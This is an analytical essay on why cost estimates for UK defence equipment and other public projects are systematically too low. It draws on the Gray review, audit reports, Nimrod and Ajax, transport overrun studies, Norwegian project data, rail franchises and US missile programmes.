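If the board will pay up to £150m, it refuses the honest sponsor and approves the other two. The correction gives the right figure for the sponsor who understated the cost by the usual amount, but it overstates the honest sponsor's cost. Next year the honest sponsor will ask for £100m. A sponsor who wants a corrected figure of £100m now has to submit about £71m.

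The mark-up would work if every sponsor understated costs by the same proportion, because the board could still compare projects fairly. But each sponsor gains by going slightly lower than the rest, limited only by how low a figure the scrutiny staff will believe. That limit is probably loosest for new technology, where staff have few earlier projects for comparison.

The ministry's estimates for new equipment were too low, but Gray found that teams inflated their requests for money to maintain existing equipment. Everyone expected an across-the-board cut, so teams asked for the ideal amount in the hope that the reduced sum would cover what they needed. As a result, it was unclear how large the real gap in the maintenance budgets was, or whether some areas exaggerated more than others. In both cases, people adjust the figure to allow for what the approver will do to it.

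British government guidance includes formal mark-ups for optimism, but officials have some freedom in applying them. Cahal Moran, a behavioural economist, recommends a narrower range of percentages to reduce that freedom. He also wants to end the practice of lowering the mark-up as a project team identifies risks, because optimism also affects how well people think they have dealt with those risks. For the armoured vehicle, a sponsor that persuaded the board to cut the mark-up from 40% to 10% would raise its £100m estimate to only £110m, when the true cost was £140m.

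The ministry could keep a central reserve instead of adjusting each estimate, which would avoid punishing honest sponsors. According to RAND's *Assessing the challenges in UK defence equipment acquisition*, people in the field accept the need for contingency funds in theory but do not budget for them in practice. In his 2012 lecture, Smith blamed political and bureaucratic pressure to treat the world as more predictable than it is, which he called "certainty bias". A reserve is also an obvious target in a ministry with too many projects, because the unspent money could go towards another frigate.

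### Why ministers and the Treasury don't stop it

Ministers could refuse low estimates, and they have to explain overruns to Parliament. *UK defence inflation and cost escalation* (Hartley, 2016) uses public choice theory and game theory to explain optimism in defence projects. Public choice theory assumes that politicians and officials pursue their own interests, such as votes, budgets and promotion. Hartley calls the result optimism bias, though on this account much of it is a rational response to the rules rather than an error of judgement. DRDC, Canada's defence research agency, similarly concludes that the different incentives of parties and bureaucracies produce worse results than the country could get.

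A minister gains from announcing a vehicle today, and a successor will probably answer for the cost. Ministers also gain from having a long list of ships and aircraft on order, because it reassures the public. Gray blamed successive governments for lacking the political will to tell voters that there was not enough money for all of it. The 1998 review promised two aircraft carriers without fully costing them. Civil servants, officers and ministers all assumed that the bulge in later spending would resolve itself, as earlier bulges had. Officials also had little encouragement to recommend anything painful, because the services, industry and MPs could lobby ministers to reverse what the ministry's board recommended.

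Gray also gave the best case that a minister who tolerated an overfull plan was serving the country. During the Cold War, a force that existed partly on paper could still help to deter the Soviet Union, which had similar problems. Britain could also speed up half-built projects if a threat grew. Gray thought the argument had lost its force by 2009, when British troops were fighting in Afghanistan and needed equipment that worked.

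The Treasury has less reason to tolerate low estimates, and it did not believe them. It protected itself by limiting the cash that the ministry could spend each year, so it did not have to find out which estimates were wrong. When a project overran, the limit stayed the same and the ministry had to delay something, so the cost of the bad estimate fell on the defence budget. This is a reasonable way to protect public money if you distrust every figure equally, but it removes much of the Treasury's interest in correcting any one of them. It also made the Treasury unwilling to promise the ministry long-term money, which Gray thought an honest plan needed.

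Rising defence prices are weaker evidence of this behaviour than they seem. Reilly, who applies public choice theory to the American military, reports that defence prices rose faster than prices in the wider economy, by a factor of 1.3 between 1947 and 2020. Much of that rise could happen even with perfect estimates, because each generation of weapons is more complex than the last. A low estimate causes an overrun on one project, but it adds to the general rise in cost mainly by helping the sponsor to start projects that the country could not otherwise have afforded. Evidence for the incentive argument therefore has to come from comparing estimates with final costs, and from people who saw officials choose the figures.

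Smith said in 2012 that solving the problem was "in nobody's interest". He gave France as a partial exception, because its procurement agency employs engineers who do not belong to any of the services and it regularly cancels projects that go over budget. Gray, however, had heard from the French that their difficulties were almost identical to Britain's. Chatham House's *Will the UK’s Defence Investment Plan finally be honest about Britain’s defence* (2026) reports research that found dishonesty throughout British defence planning, from self-deception to "alchemy" with budgets and lying for self-interest. The investment plan, which is supposed to set out what the country will buy, was due in autumn 2025 but had not appeared when the article came out.

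## What the reviews of British defence buying found

Gray could see the ministry's confidential forecasts from before Main Gate, the main investment decision, so he could compare final costs with the first estimates as well as with the published budgets. He found that costs grew by an average of 42% from the Initial Gate estimate, and that about two thirds of the growth came before Main Gate. Bidders had not yet signed a build contract by then, which is a reason to examine the buyer's own figures. To judge whether anyone on the buyer's side knew those figures were low, Gray and later inquiries had to rely mainly on what people told them.

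### How much the estimates grew, and when

Gray's team, which included consultants from the strategy firm L.E.K., took most of its data from a DE&S database. From April 2004 the ministry required project teams to record their approvals there, along with monthly forecasts of cost and delivery date. The February 2009 copy that Gray used covered 165 equipment projects. His team added 12 from National Audit Office reports, filled gaps from business cases, and interviewed about 50 project teams. They also held more than 200 discussions with officials, officers, firms and foreign governments.

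Overruns tend to appear late in a project. Projects less than halfway from Main Gate to delivery were forecast to cost 7% less than their approved estimates, while those more than three quarters of the way were forecast to cost 13% more. To avoid flattering the ministry, Gray based his post-Main Gate averages only on projects past the three-quarter mark.

| What grew | Period | Starting estimate | Average growth | Projects |
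|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the assessment phase | Initial Gate to Main Gate | 26 months | 95% | 42 |
| Cost of the assessment phase | Initial Gate to Main Gate | £39m | 25% | 38 |
| Expected length of the build | Initial Gate to Main Gate | 43 months | 26% | 45 |
| Expected cost of the build | Initial Gate to Main Gate | £846m | 27% | 45 |
| Length of the build | After Main Gate | 44 months | 37% | 91 |
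| Cost of the build | After Main Gate | £748m | 13% | 49 |

The expected cost of the build rose by 27% between Initial Gate and Main Gate and by another 13% afterwards. Together these make a rise of about 44%, but Gray's combined figure, which includes the assessment phase, was 42%. Expected time had risen by 54% at Main Gate and by 81% at the latest forecast. Both cost and time grew more before Main Gate than after it.

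Gray took a simple average of each project's growth, so a £30m radio counts as much as a £3bn ship. After Main Gate, the costs of projects above £400m grew by 23%, while those of smaller projects did not grow on average. Gray's statement that the problem affected large and small projects alike is true of delay, but cost growth after approval occurred mostly in big projects. The National Audit Office had seen a similar concentration in the year to March 2003, when four older projects accounted for 87% of a £3.1bn rise in forecast costs.

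Only 52% of Gray's mature projects had met, or expected to meet, the delivery date approved at Main Gate, which was meant to be 90% certain. Fast-track purchases for current operations met their 90% dates 88% of the time, but Gray measured those against the latest approved date, which may have been easier to meet than the original.

### How far to trust the average

Different projects contributed to each row of the table, so the 42% does not describe any one group from start to finish. Only 15 mature projects had cost figures for the whole period, and their costs grew by 33%. Gray preferred the 42% because he thought the 15 were unusually punctual, since a slow project was less likely to have both an early estimate on file and a nearly finished build. The larger sample may be biased in the opposite direction, because the database began in 2004 and usually includes an old project only if it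 was still running then, which is more likely for projects that overrun.

The choice of unit cost matters more. In an example in Gray's appendix, the ministry approves 50 units at Main Gate for £2,350m, or £47m each. The forecast later rises 30% to £3,055m, but by then the order has fallen to 25 units and the ministry has dropped features worth £254m. Gray adds the £254m back and divides the total by 25, which gives £132m a unit, an increase of 181%.

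The total bill rose by 30%, while the price of each unit to the ministry's original specification rose by 181%. Part of the 181% comes from the smaller order rather than a poor estimate. In the example, halving the order saves only £341m, because most of the cost does not depend on quantity. Even if nothing else had gone wrong, 25 units would have cost £2,009m, or about £80m each. A fair measure of the estimator's error lies between the two percentages.

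Without the adjustments, average costs grew by 20% between Initial Gate and Main Gate and by 3% afterwards, about 24% in total. The later figure is low partly because the ministry bought less equipment than planned. More than four fifths of the growth still came before Main Gate, so Gray's finding about timing does not depend on his adjustments, but his estimate of the overrun does. He applied the adjusted growth of 42% to £82.4bn of first estimates for projects under way and projected an overrun of about £35bn. With the unadjusted growth, the extra spending would be nearer £20bn, and the rest would be the value of equipment that the forces did not get.

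Gray had little data on changed requirements before Main Gate, so he corrected the growth in that phase only for quantity. The 27% therefore includes the cost of changes such as the better radios that the army wanted for its vehicle, although he left out projects whose scope had changed fundamentally. After Main Gate he corrected for changed requirements, but only where project teams had recorded them as such. He also made no allowance for the five of the 49 projects that were going to miss at least one key requirement, or for the six more that were at risk of it. These gaps make the early growth look somewhat larger than it should, and the late growth somewhat smaller.

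Some cost growth would occur even if every 50% estimate were perfect, because a project can overspend by more than it can underspend. The invented vehicle's first estimates were £85m, £100m and £130m. Weighting them at 30%, 40% and 30% gives a rough average cost of £104.5m, about 5% above the middle figure. An effect of this size leaves most of the growth unexplained on any of Gray's measures.

### Why the early growth points to the buyer

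Firms contribute to the Initial Gate estimate, and Gray thought that they too gained from unrealistic figures until they had to commit to a price. The early cost growth does not show that firms are blameless, but the ministry adopts the estimate as its own and is responsible for checking it.

The National Audit Office drew two diagrams of what makes a defence project's budget adequate or inadequate, with many of the links marked H, M or L, apparently for high, medium and low. The first, *Adequacy of Budgets for Assessment Phase*, contains only factors on the ministry's side, such as its optimism, its estimating and risk management, and its habit of running large projects over many years. Firms appear only in the second diagram, which covers the build. The diagrams come without data, so they record the auditors' judgement, but it agrees with Gray's measurements about where to look first.

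The best innocent explanation for rising estimates is that the ministry learns more during assessment, for example when trials show that an engine is too weak. That explains why estimates change, but not why they mostly rise. If the first figures had been sound 50% estimates, trials should have lowered about as many as they raised. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Improving the performance of major defence equipment contracts* (2021), nine of 12 later programmes had become more expensive between the early business case and the main decision, three of them by more than 50%. With so few programmes, nine or more would still rise about 7% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely.

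Estimates can also rise without any bias. The sponsor may ask for more. And if planners choose projects partly because they look cheap, many of those they choose will have estimates that happened to be too low.

Estimators may also have relied too much on old prices. Gray's appendix describes a model from HVR, a maker of cost-estimating tools, which compares new projects with similar ones from as far back as the 1940s. Corrected for inflation and size, unit costs rose by an average of 1.4% a year across 17 kinds of equipment. At that rate, a vehicle costs 42% more than one from 25 years earlier (the match with Gray's average is a coincidence). A team that corrected the old vehicle's price only for inflation would therefore estimate far too low, and might do so in good faith. But the ministry could have used the trend, so even a good-faith error could still involve the mildest degree of buyer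 complicity.

The National Audit Office's 2003 figures showed that the costs and delivery dates of more than two thirds of projects had drifted from the 50% estimates towards the approved 90% limits, and that a very few had gone beyond them. Some projects had used up most or all of the gap between the two soon after Main Gate. For the invented vehicle, that would mean using up the £18m between £127m and £145m when the build had hardly begun.

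The auditors concluded that "optimism continues to govern the initial appraisal of projects". They measured the drift, but optimism is their explanation for it, and a team that misunderstood its technology would produce the same drift. In their clearest example, the ministry chose to skip the formal assessment phase for a new fleet of support vehicles, partly to get them sooner. Neither the ministry nor the firms understood the requirement well enough, and the competition overran.

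### Better estimates that the ministry did not use

Gray's strongest evidence of buyer complicity comes from cases where a higher estimate existed at the time. He described independent estimates that the ministry left out of its equipment plan, and several high-level benchmark costings that showed project teams had significantly underestimated their costs. One example was a study from February 2005, the date of an HVR review of the ministry's top 20 programmes. The projects' eventual performance supported the benchmarks.

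This comes close to meeting the full definition of buyer complicity. The sponsors gained from the lower figures, somebody had produced a better estimate, and the teams' estimates stayed low. But Gray did not say how many benchmarks there were, who saw them, how large the gaps were, or whether other benchmarks had proved too high. An approver who never received the HVR figures could not have acted on them, although the ministry as a whole could have.

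Gray also found evidence that planners had left out costs they knew about. Some were contractual commitments that the ministry hoped to avoid, and planners sometimes omitted the cost of continuing core activities because it was inconvenient. Optimism about technology cannot explain the omission of a signed contract. If officials really expected to renegotiate, the omission might have been a gamble rather than a deception, but the plan should still have shown the cost until they succeeded. He named no projects and gave no amounts, so it is impossible to judge how much of the shortfall these omissions caused.

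His account of how estimates were checked came mostly from interviews. People told him that project teams had little appetite for independent review and that much of the scrutiny before board meetings was "box ticking". Independent cost checks had struggled to gain influence, particularly when they contradicted the team's figure or threatened its approval. If that is accurate, the checking was biased against estimates higher than the team's.

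Gray found that 68% of the sponsor's heads of capability, and those above them, came from single-service backgrounds. The services largely controlled these officers' promotion, which gave the officers a career motive to ask for low figures or let them pass. The evidence that they did so comes, again, from interviews.

Many people told Gray that the ministry's changes to requirements were a major cause of overruns, but the database did not show this. Over five years, project teams attributed 86% of the delay after Main Gate to technical factors, which accounted for only 11% of the cost increases. The teams chose the categories themselves, and Gray suspected that they had recorded some changes to requirements under other headings. But the interviewees may have been repeating a familiar complaint, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

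Gray blamed these failures on incentives and did not accuse individuals of bad conduct. His review was not designed to find misconduct, since the defence secretary had asked him how to improve the system and he depended on the cooperation of the people who worked in it.

### What the firms contributed

If low bids were the main cause of overruns, contracts that make the firm pay for its own mistakes should prevent most of them. Gray's figures partly support this. On firm-price contracts, where the price stays the same, costs grew by about 4% after Main Gate. On fixed-price contracts, where the price can move with inflation, they grew by about 13%, the same as the average for all projects. Costs grew most, by about 36%, on target-cost contracts, where the two sides share savings and overruns.

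These groups are small because Gray had only 49 projects to divide among five categories. He also suspected that firms bidding a firm or fixed price added more money for risk at the start, so a small overrun may only reflect a higher estimate. He thought the ministry weakened its own contracts by changing its orders and slowing the work. In December 2008, for example, it delayed the two aircraft carriers, which saved £110m in one year but added an estimated £1bn to the total cost, an increase that no contract with the shipbuilders could have prevented.

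The National Audit Office's *Adequacy of Budget for Demonstration & Manufacture Phase* links firms' behaviour to the state of their market. As the world market for weapons shrank and defence companies merged, a firm could see a single contract as essential to its survival. The ministry's policy of holding competitions for nearly everything put further pressure on bidders. In the auditors' map, these pressures lead to a "must win" attitude and then to a willingness to accept an unrealistic contract, one whose budget and schedule are not enough to deliver the equipment. The ministry's optimism affects the same budget, and the two effects can add up without either side deceiving the other.

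Both sides of the Nimrod patrol aircraft contract explained themselves in public. In the Public Accounts Committee's *MOD* (2004), a transcript from 23 February that year, Mike Turner, the chief executive of BAE Systems, told MPs that the company should not have taken the contract in the mid-1990s. He said it had wanted to keep its engineers and factories in work until the next fighter aircraft, and was dealing with a monopsony, in which the only buyer set the terms. But he also said that the project's managers had persuaded the board that the contract would make a profit, although less than 1% of the project's money had gone on reducing risk beforehand, compared with the 15% that Smart Acquisition later recommended.

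Both explanations can be true. A board that badly wants a contract for strategic reasons is easily persuaded that the contract will be profitable, which is what Smith means by a motivated belief. Turner had an interest in presenting the mistake as honest, since MPs were accusing the company of relying on taxpayers to rescue it.

Sir Kevin Tebbit, the ministry's permanent secretary, said it had not held BAE to the agreed price because the losses were damaging the company so badly that the ministry risked not getting the aircraft at all. He said it also had to consider some £37bn of other business with BAE over the following years. The ministry renegotiated, and the order fell from 21 aircraft to 18. On Tebbit's figures, it paid industry an extra £303m and carried a further £225m in interest, an internal accounting charge for the delay.

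Bidding low is less risky for a firm that expects to be rescued, and Tebbit's answer gave every large supplier some reason to expect a rescue. However, BAE lost £800m on Nimrod, which does not fit the usual account of firms bidding low and getting their money back later. The hearing is also limited evidence of buyer complicity, because neither man told Steinberg, the MP questioning them, that the ministry had held a higher estimate in the 1990s. Both sides could have had a better estimate if they had done more early work.

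During the questioning, Steinberg brought up Sir Raymond Lygo, a former head of the company, who had reportedly said that it took on contracts knowing that the ministry would have to pay in the end. Turner had denied this. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *It is broke — and it's time to fix it* (2023), Lord Levene, who reformed defence buying in the 1980s, referred MPs to old video footage in which Lygo admitted that firms worked out the ministry's budget, bid that amount and planned to make their profit as the project went on. The best-known admission from industry therefore comes from one man, cited in two inquiries 19 years apart.

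Alan Blackwell, a retired colonel who had managed programmes at DE&S, gave the committee a similar account. He wrote that firms can safely bid low because they expect the ministry to change its mind, and they can charge for each change. Executives from BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin denied that this still happened, and Lockheed's Paul Livingston said he "would be fired for that". Blackwell had seen the process only from the buyer's side, the executives had an obvious interest in their answer, and none of them produced figures. A senior industry figure with less to gain from his answer told Gray that firms made more money from the ministry under the existing arrangements but wanted a sounder programme anyway.

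### Whether estimates are still too low

*Persistent Challenges in UK Defence Equipment Acquisition* (Retter, Black and colleagues, 2021), published by RAND, tries to explain for the National Audit Office why the same problems kept returning. RAND's list of findings includes a "culture of optimism" that distorts planning, and moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the consequences. Under the British system, poor delivery has only limited consequences for those responsible, and lessons are learned slowly because institutional memory is weak. The paper discusses causes and does not newly measure how far estimates were out, but it is useful as the opinion of outsiders drawing on decades of research into defence buying.

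The ministry gave the House of Commons Defence Committee figures that are harder to reconcile with a culture of optimism. Of DE&S's 44 largest completed programmes that had entered service since 2017, 73% met their 50% estimate for cost and 52% met it for time. The committee thought the result for time was poor and called the use of 50% estimates a symptom of the conspiracy of optimism.

But 52% is almost exactly what accurate 50% estimates would produce. The 73% suggests that the cost estimates were, if anything, cautious. If each programme had had an even chance, at least 32 of the 44 would have met their estimates only about once in 500 tries. (This treats the programmes as independent, and they shared a budget and an inflation rate.)

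These figures are the best evidence that British cost estimates are no longer systematically low, at least at the stage they cover. If the 50% estimates date from Main Gate or later, the figures leave out the phase in which Gray found most of the growth, and in which nine of the Public Accounts Committee's 12 programmes became more expensive. They also cover only completed programmes, which excludes the troubled Ajax armoured vehicle. And they show how many programmes met their estimates but not how badly the others missed, so a few very large overruns could outweigh all the successes.

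The committee's witnesses described a much worse record than the ministry's figures showed. In the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Francis Tusa called the conspiracy of optimism arguably the biggest single problem in defence buying. He said people who warned that a project would not work were told that the head of their service did not want to hear it. Dominic Nicholls of the *Telegraph* blamed government more than industry. He said the government's signals all amounted to wanting twice as much for half the price, so he could not really blame firms for agreeing. Both men are journalists who had followed defence closely, and journalists naturally give more attention to programmes in trouble than to the 32 that met their cost estimates.

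David Williams, the ministry's permanent secretary in 2023, accepted there was a problem but described it differently from Tusa. He told the committee that the ministry and industry had different expectations of what was achievable, and that firms could be too optimistic about technical risk. On his account, the two sides misunderstood each other, which is almost the opposite of sharing an interest in a low figure.

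The Ajax programme shows how even a reasonable estimate can mislead. The target date for the army to first use the vehicles, July 2020, was estimated to have only a 50% chance of being met, but people treated it as a commitment. Clive Sheldon, a lawyer who reviewed the programme for the ministry, found that optimism had often kept senior people from hearing about problems.

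## Evidence from outside British defence

British defence could be a special case because the ministry is almost the only customer for the equipment it buys, few firms can supply it, and it kept its early forecasts from the public. A city that wants a tram line has more builders to choose from and usually has to argue about the price in public. If the city's estimates are also low, and the people who want the tram gain from that, then the shared interest in low figures does not depend on conditions peculiar to defence. Researchers in other fields have measured low estimates on a larger scale than Gray could, but they say less about whether anyone on the buyer's side had a more accurate figure.

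### Roads, railways and bridges

The best-known figures come from transport. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, collected 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects in 20 countries, worth US$90bn in total. They compared each project's final construction cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, adjusting for inflation. Where that estimate had not survived, they used the nearest available, usually a later one, which would make the overruns look smaller.

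The final cost exceeded the estimate in 86% of the transport projects, and the average overrun was 28%. Rail was worst at 45%, followed by bridges and tunnels at 34% and roads at 20%. In British defence terms, the estimates behaved like 14% estimates, which have a 14% chance of not being exceeded. The decision to build corresponds roughly to Main Gate, after which Gray found average growth of 13%. Transport planners seem to have done about twice as badly, but the comparison is loose because Gray adjusted for changes in quantity and requirements.

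Flyvbjerg and colleagues explained the pattern by elimination. Honest mistakes should make estimates too high about as often as too low, and the errors should shrink as methods improve. These estimates were nearly all too low, and the projects with usable dates showed no improvement over 70 years. The researchers also rejected sincere optimism, because they doubted that a whole profession would fail to learn for so long. That left economic and political self-interest, and they concluded that lying best explained the figures. Other researchers dispute this reasoning. Flyvbjerg and colleagues did not claim final proof, and their data cover estimated and actual costs but not what anyone involved believed.

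They relied on the American planning scholar Martin Wachs for evidence of what forecasters believed. Wachs had interviewed officials, consultants and planners about public transport schemes. Planners, engineers and economists told him that they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors and get projects started. One planner had repeatedly lowered the cost of a scheme and raised its expected passenger numbers for a local elected official who wanted it to go ahead. This case meets all three conditions for buyer complicity, since the official gained, the planner had a more realistic figure, and the less realistic one went forward. It also fits Currie's account better than Smith's. But Wachs studied only a few schemes, and he acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

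Some of the people Wachs interviewed had a more public-spirited reason for keeping estimates low, which was that they thought a generous figure would encourage contractors to spend it all. The official who tells bidders that the budget is £100m may be thinking along the same lines. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that a low estimate also makes a project look like better value than its rivals, so it can take money from a scheme that deserved it more, a loss that has to be weighed against any saving on the contract.

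Rail may have done worse than roads because of how governments hand out money. American cities compete for a limited pot of federal rail grants, whereas states receive most of their highway money by formula. A state transport department with a fixed budget has little to gain from a low estimate and some reason to want an accurate one. Flyvbjerg and colleagues offered this explanation only as speculation, and railways may simply be harder to cost. Still, the difference is what one would expect from the incentive argument, because a low estimate helps only where the price affects the chance of approval.

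### What happens before the decision to build

Flyvbjerg and colleagues measured cost growth from the decision to build, so their data exclude the earlier phase, in which Gray found most of the growth. Researchers at Concept, a Norwegian programme funded by the finance ministry, followed 12 public projects from the first proposal. *Early Underestimation of Costs* (Welde, 2014) reports how the estimates changed in each phase. The amounts in the table, in billions of Norwegian kroner, are calculated back from Welde's figures for five of the projects.

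| Project | First estimate | Approved budget | Final cost | Growth before approval | Growth after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holmenkollen ski arena | 0.05 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1,291% | 186% |
| Oslo opera house | 1.3 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 224% | 17% |
| Skjold torpedo boats | 2.3 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 145% | −8% |
| Navy frigates | 9.1 | 18.5 | 24.7 | 104% | 34% |
| Hardanger Bridge | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 70% | 8% |

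The torpedo boats cost more than twice the first estimate, yet they count as a success by the usual measure because they came in 8% under the approved budget. Across all 12 projects, estimates grew by an average of about 350% before approval. A few projects such as Holmenkollen pull that average up, and the median was 187%. In the ten projects with figures for the build, costs grew by a further 46% on average, with a median of 33%.

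These percentages are not typical of Norwegian projects. *Low estimates* (Andersen, Samset and Welde, 2016) describes its sample as small and made up of projects with exceptional early increases. Wider samples show the same pattern on a smaller scale. *Cost escalations in the front-end of projects* (Welde and Odeck, 2017) found substantial early cost growth among Norwegian road projects that later had only small overruns. *Kostnadskontroll i prosjekters tidligfase* (Welde, Aass and Haaskjold, 2025), a review, includes figures for such roads.

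| Starting point | Average growth to final cost | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| First mention in parliament | 53% | 15 |
| Priority in the national transport plan | 38% | 21 |
| Approved budget | 1% | 31 |

The review also describes Swedish research in which costs rose by an average of 69% between planning and the formal decision, and by 1% during the build. In both countries, almost all the understatement occurred before approval, when the sponsor was still making its case and bidders had less influence. An auditor who looked only at approved budgets would therefore have seen almost no problem.

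The people who proposed the Norwegian projects often did not have to pay for them. The first estimate for Holmenkollen, which Oslo wanted to upgrade for the 2011 skiing world championships, came from an association that promotes skiing. A Rotary club first suggested the Ryfast road tunnel near Stavanger. Volden (2019), in *Public funding, perverse incentives, and counterproductive outcomes*, argues that when the state pays and one district benefits, the district treats the project as free and has no reason to question its value. She studied eight Norwegian projects where she expected such problems, and found that poor results tended to occur where the funding terms encouraged them. Because she selected the cases this way, they show that the incentive can do harm but not how often it does.

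There is much less evidence that anyone understated costs on purpose. In Welde's 2014 list of causes, underestimated risk appears in nine of the 12 projects and deliberate underestimation in only one, a hospital. Some sponsors split a project up, so that the first figure covered only part of it, or enlarged it later for strategic reasons. Counting these, five of the 12 projects, including the frigates, had at least one political cause. The list records the researchers' judgement, and deliberate understatement is hard to detect.

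Many projects also became larger. *Cost Escalation before the Formal Decision to Build* (Welde, 2018) gives the example of Rogfast, an undersea road tunnel whose estimate rose from 3.4bn kroner in 2002 to 16.8bn in 2017, after adjusting for inflation. Over those years the tunnel became 20% longer, and its design changed from one tube with two lanes to two tubes with four lanes in total. Welde acknowledged that "an improved road" can mean different things at different times. Some of the increase was therefore for a better road, but planning had started on the basis of the cheaper version.

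Norwegian approvers eventually saw higher figures. Welde's 2018 slides cover 38 road and rail projects whose estimates rose by an average of 49% between one national transport plan and the next. The government expressed concern, but planning continued. Sponsors can learn from this that an early low figure carries little risk, even when ministers go ahead openly on the higher one.

In Australia the gain to politicians is easier to identify. Terrill and Danks, whose work the 2025 Norwegian review summarises, studied 836 transport projects and found a median overrun of zero but an average of 24%, so a small number of projects with large overruns raised the average. They traced these overruns to politicians who promised a road or railway at a particular price too early, often before an election. A minister who has named a price in a campaign has good reason not to want a higher estimate. Changes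 in scope explained only 11% of the cost increases, and Terrill and Danks attributed the rest to underestimates linked to those early promises.

### Public service contracts

Governments also pay firms to run services such as immigration centres and community health care. In *Just Another Paperclip?*, a study of the British market for these services, Sturgess (2017) argues that ministers, officials and contractors collectively deceive themselves about large contracts. He calls this "systemic self-deception" and thinks separating buyer from contractor can make it worse when nobody has the authority to challenge assumptions.

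An association of contractors commissioned the study, and Sturgess had previously run a think tank funded by Serco, one of the largest contractors. He interviewed 78 people, mostly executives, and only seven were current or former civil servants. His account of how officials think therefore comes largely from people who sell to them. But he took several of his cases from official reviews and National Audit Office reports, not from the interviews.

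The government opened the Yarl's Wood immigration removal centre to a timetable that ministers wanted for political reasons. Staff widely regarded the timetable as unachievable but did not believe they were allowed to say so. A review traced the origins of the 2002 riots and fire there to that timetable. Like the people in British defence who told Gray about pressure for an "acceptable" cost, the staff had a better estimate but were too junior to use it.

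A later contract for health care at the same centre is better evidence of buyer complicity. The National Health Service had a recent assessment of the detainees' health needs but did not base the specification on it. It invited bids and planned to review the specification after awarding the contract. It did this because it was short of time, and the judgement was about need rather than cost, but the buyer had better information and set it aside.

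The Home Office's e-borders contract, which was meant to collect data on travellers, seems better described as a case of ignorance. The department signed it in late 2007 with a business case that did not mention the legal limits on collecting such data. It first commissioned specialist advice on them in 2010, as it was ending the contract. The department could have sought that advice earlier, so its ignorance still counts as complicity, though of the mildest degree.

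Public bodies can also submit overoptimistic bids. Two NHS trusts formed UnitingCare, which won a five-year contract for community services in Cambridgeshire and Peterborough by promising much larger savings than its more experienced private rivals. The contract ended after eight months because the two sides could not agree on costs. The rivals' bids were not independent estimates, since private firms had their own reasons to ask for more, but the large gap between their bids and UnitingCare's gave the buyer a reason to check the winning bid.

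One senior civil servant told Sturgess that when two firms both held to prices that looked far too low, he thought he had to choose the cheaper one, even if he doubted that it could keep going at that price. Other interviewees thought that officials took the lowest bid because nobody would sack them for it. The civil servant's account is a rare one from the buyer's side. He did not need to believe the price or profit from it to accept the bid, because procurement practice made rejecting it harder. But he is one anonymous official describing what he would do, and Sturgess does not say which contracts were affected.

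Sturgess also reports that Steve Robson, a senior Treasury official in the 1990s, believed agencies lied about costs and benefits until ministers had made an announcement. Robson supported private financing of public projects partly because he expected it to stop this. Sturgess approves of Robson's view but calls the practice self-deception, which is a different accusation from lying. The practice Robson described, as Sturgess reports it, is Currie's entryism.

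### Rail franchises

In rail franchising, the optimistic figure is a revenue forecast that is too high rather than a cost estimate that is too low. The government gives a firm the right to run trains on a line for several years. The firm keeps the fares and, if the line is profitable, promises the government a payment. A firm that forecasts rapid growth in fares can promise a larger payment and win the franchise. *Sold to the slyest bidder* (2012), an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, explains that the government may not mind this "overbidding" at first, because taxpayers are due to receive more money and, on paper, the bidder bears the loss if the forecast is wrong.

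Britain's InterCity East Coast rail franchise twice went to a bidder with an optimistic revenue forecast. GNER forecast revenue growth of 9.9% between May 2005 and June 2006 but achieved 3.3%, and it defaulted in late 2006. The Department for Transport then held another competition, which National Express won in 2007 by offering £1.4bn over seven and a half years. Its bid assumed that revenue would grow by 5–12% a year.

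Much depends on that forecast. At 8.5% growth, the middle of the range, £100 of fares in the first year becomes £150 after five years, but at GNER's 3.3% it becomes only £118. The trains cost about the same to run either way, so almost all of the missing £32 has to come out of the firm's profit and the money it owes the government.

National Express missed its targets from very early on, which Oxera attributes to the economic downturn, and a publicly owned company took over the trains. Ending the contract cost the department about £250m, and it lost another £330m to £380m in expected payments. If those sums are on the same basis as the original £1.4bn offer, the department was left with about £770m to £820m. Taxpayers would have received more from a cautious rival that offered £900m and paid it in full, although its bid would have looked £500m worse at the award.

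The officials who judged the bids in 2007 could have checked them against GNER's results on the same line. That alone does not make the department complicit, because one poor year is a weak guide to the next seven, and a downturn can make a reasonable forecast wrong. Oxera does not describe how the officials tested the bid. The case shows that the department gained from the high figure and could have questioned it, but not that it failed to do so.

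Bidders also had less to lose than the contract implied. A firm usually runs a franchise through a separate company, which can fail without the parent firm failing too. Oxera cites a 2004 study by Guasch, which found that governments and operators had renegotiated 55% of transport concessions. Bidders could therefore hope for the kind of relief that the ministry gave BAE on Nimrod.

Sometimes the state makes the optimistic forecast itself. In 1998, when the Department for Transport guaranteed the debt of High Speed 1, the line to the Channel Tunnel, it also forecast passenger numbers. After the line opened in 2007, numbers were 30% lower than forecast, and taxpayers were left responsible for £4.8bn of debt. Oxera warned that firms may base their bids on official forecasts because they think they cannot win with a lower figure. A high bid then seems to confirm the government's forecast, although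 the bidder has only copied it.

### American weapons programmes

The United States has a large defence budget and its own independent cost estimators, so it is a good test of whether a better cost estimate changes the decision. In *Behavioral Biases within Defense Acquisition*, Mortlock and Dew (2021) looked for errors of judgement in three American programmes, one to buy a helmet, one a missile and one an infantry vehicle. In all three, they found signs of excessive optimism, overconfidence in detailed plans and difficulty making trade-offs.

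The Joint Common Missile is the most useful case. The US army and navy wanted it to replace three older weapons. In 2004 they planned to develop it in 48 months and buy the missiles for an average of $108,000 each. The Pentagon's independent estimators expected development to take between 74 and 144 months and each missile to cost $153,000, 42% more. The senior official responsible approved the services' plan anyway, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme about six months later. A less ambitious successor did not reach the same approval stage until 2015.

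Here the approver had both figures, so the sponsors did not hide the higher one. Mortlock and Dew do not record any reason given at the time for accepting a plan that depended on the lower figure. Nor do they show that the independent estimate was right, which nobody can know because the missile was never finished. They explain why the sponsors did not change the plan. More time or money would not have fitted the budgets already set, and a simpler missile might have lost the support of the troops who wanted it. Those are incentives, although Mortlock and Dew classify the result mainly as bias.

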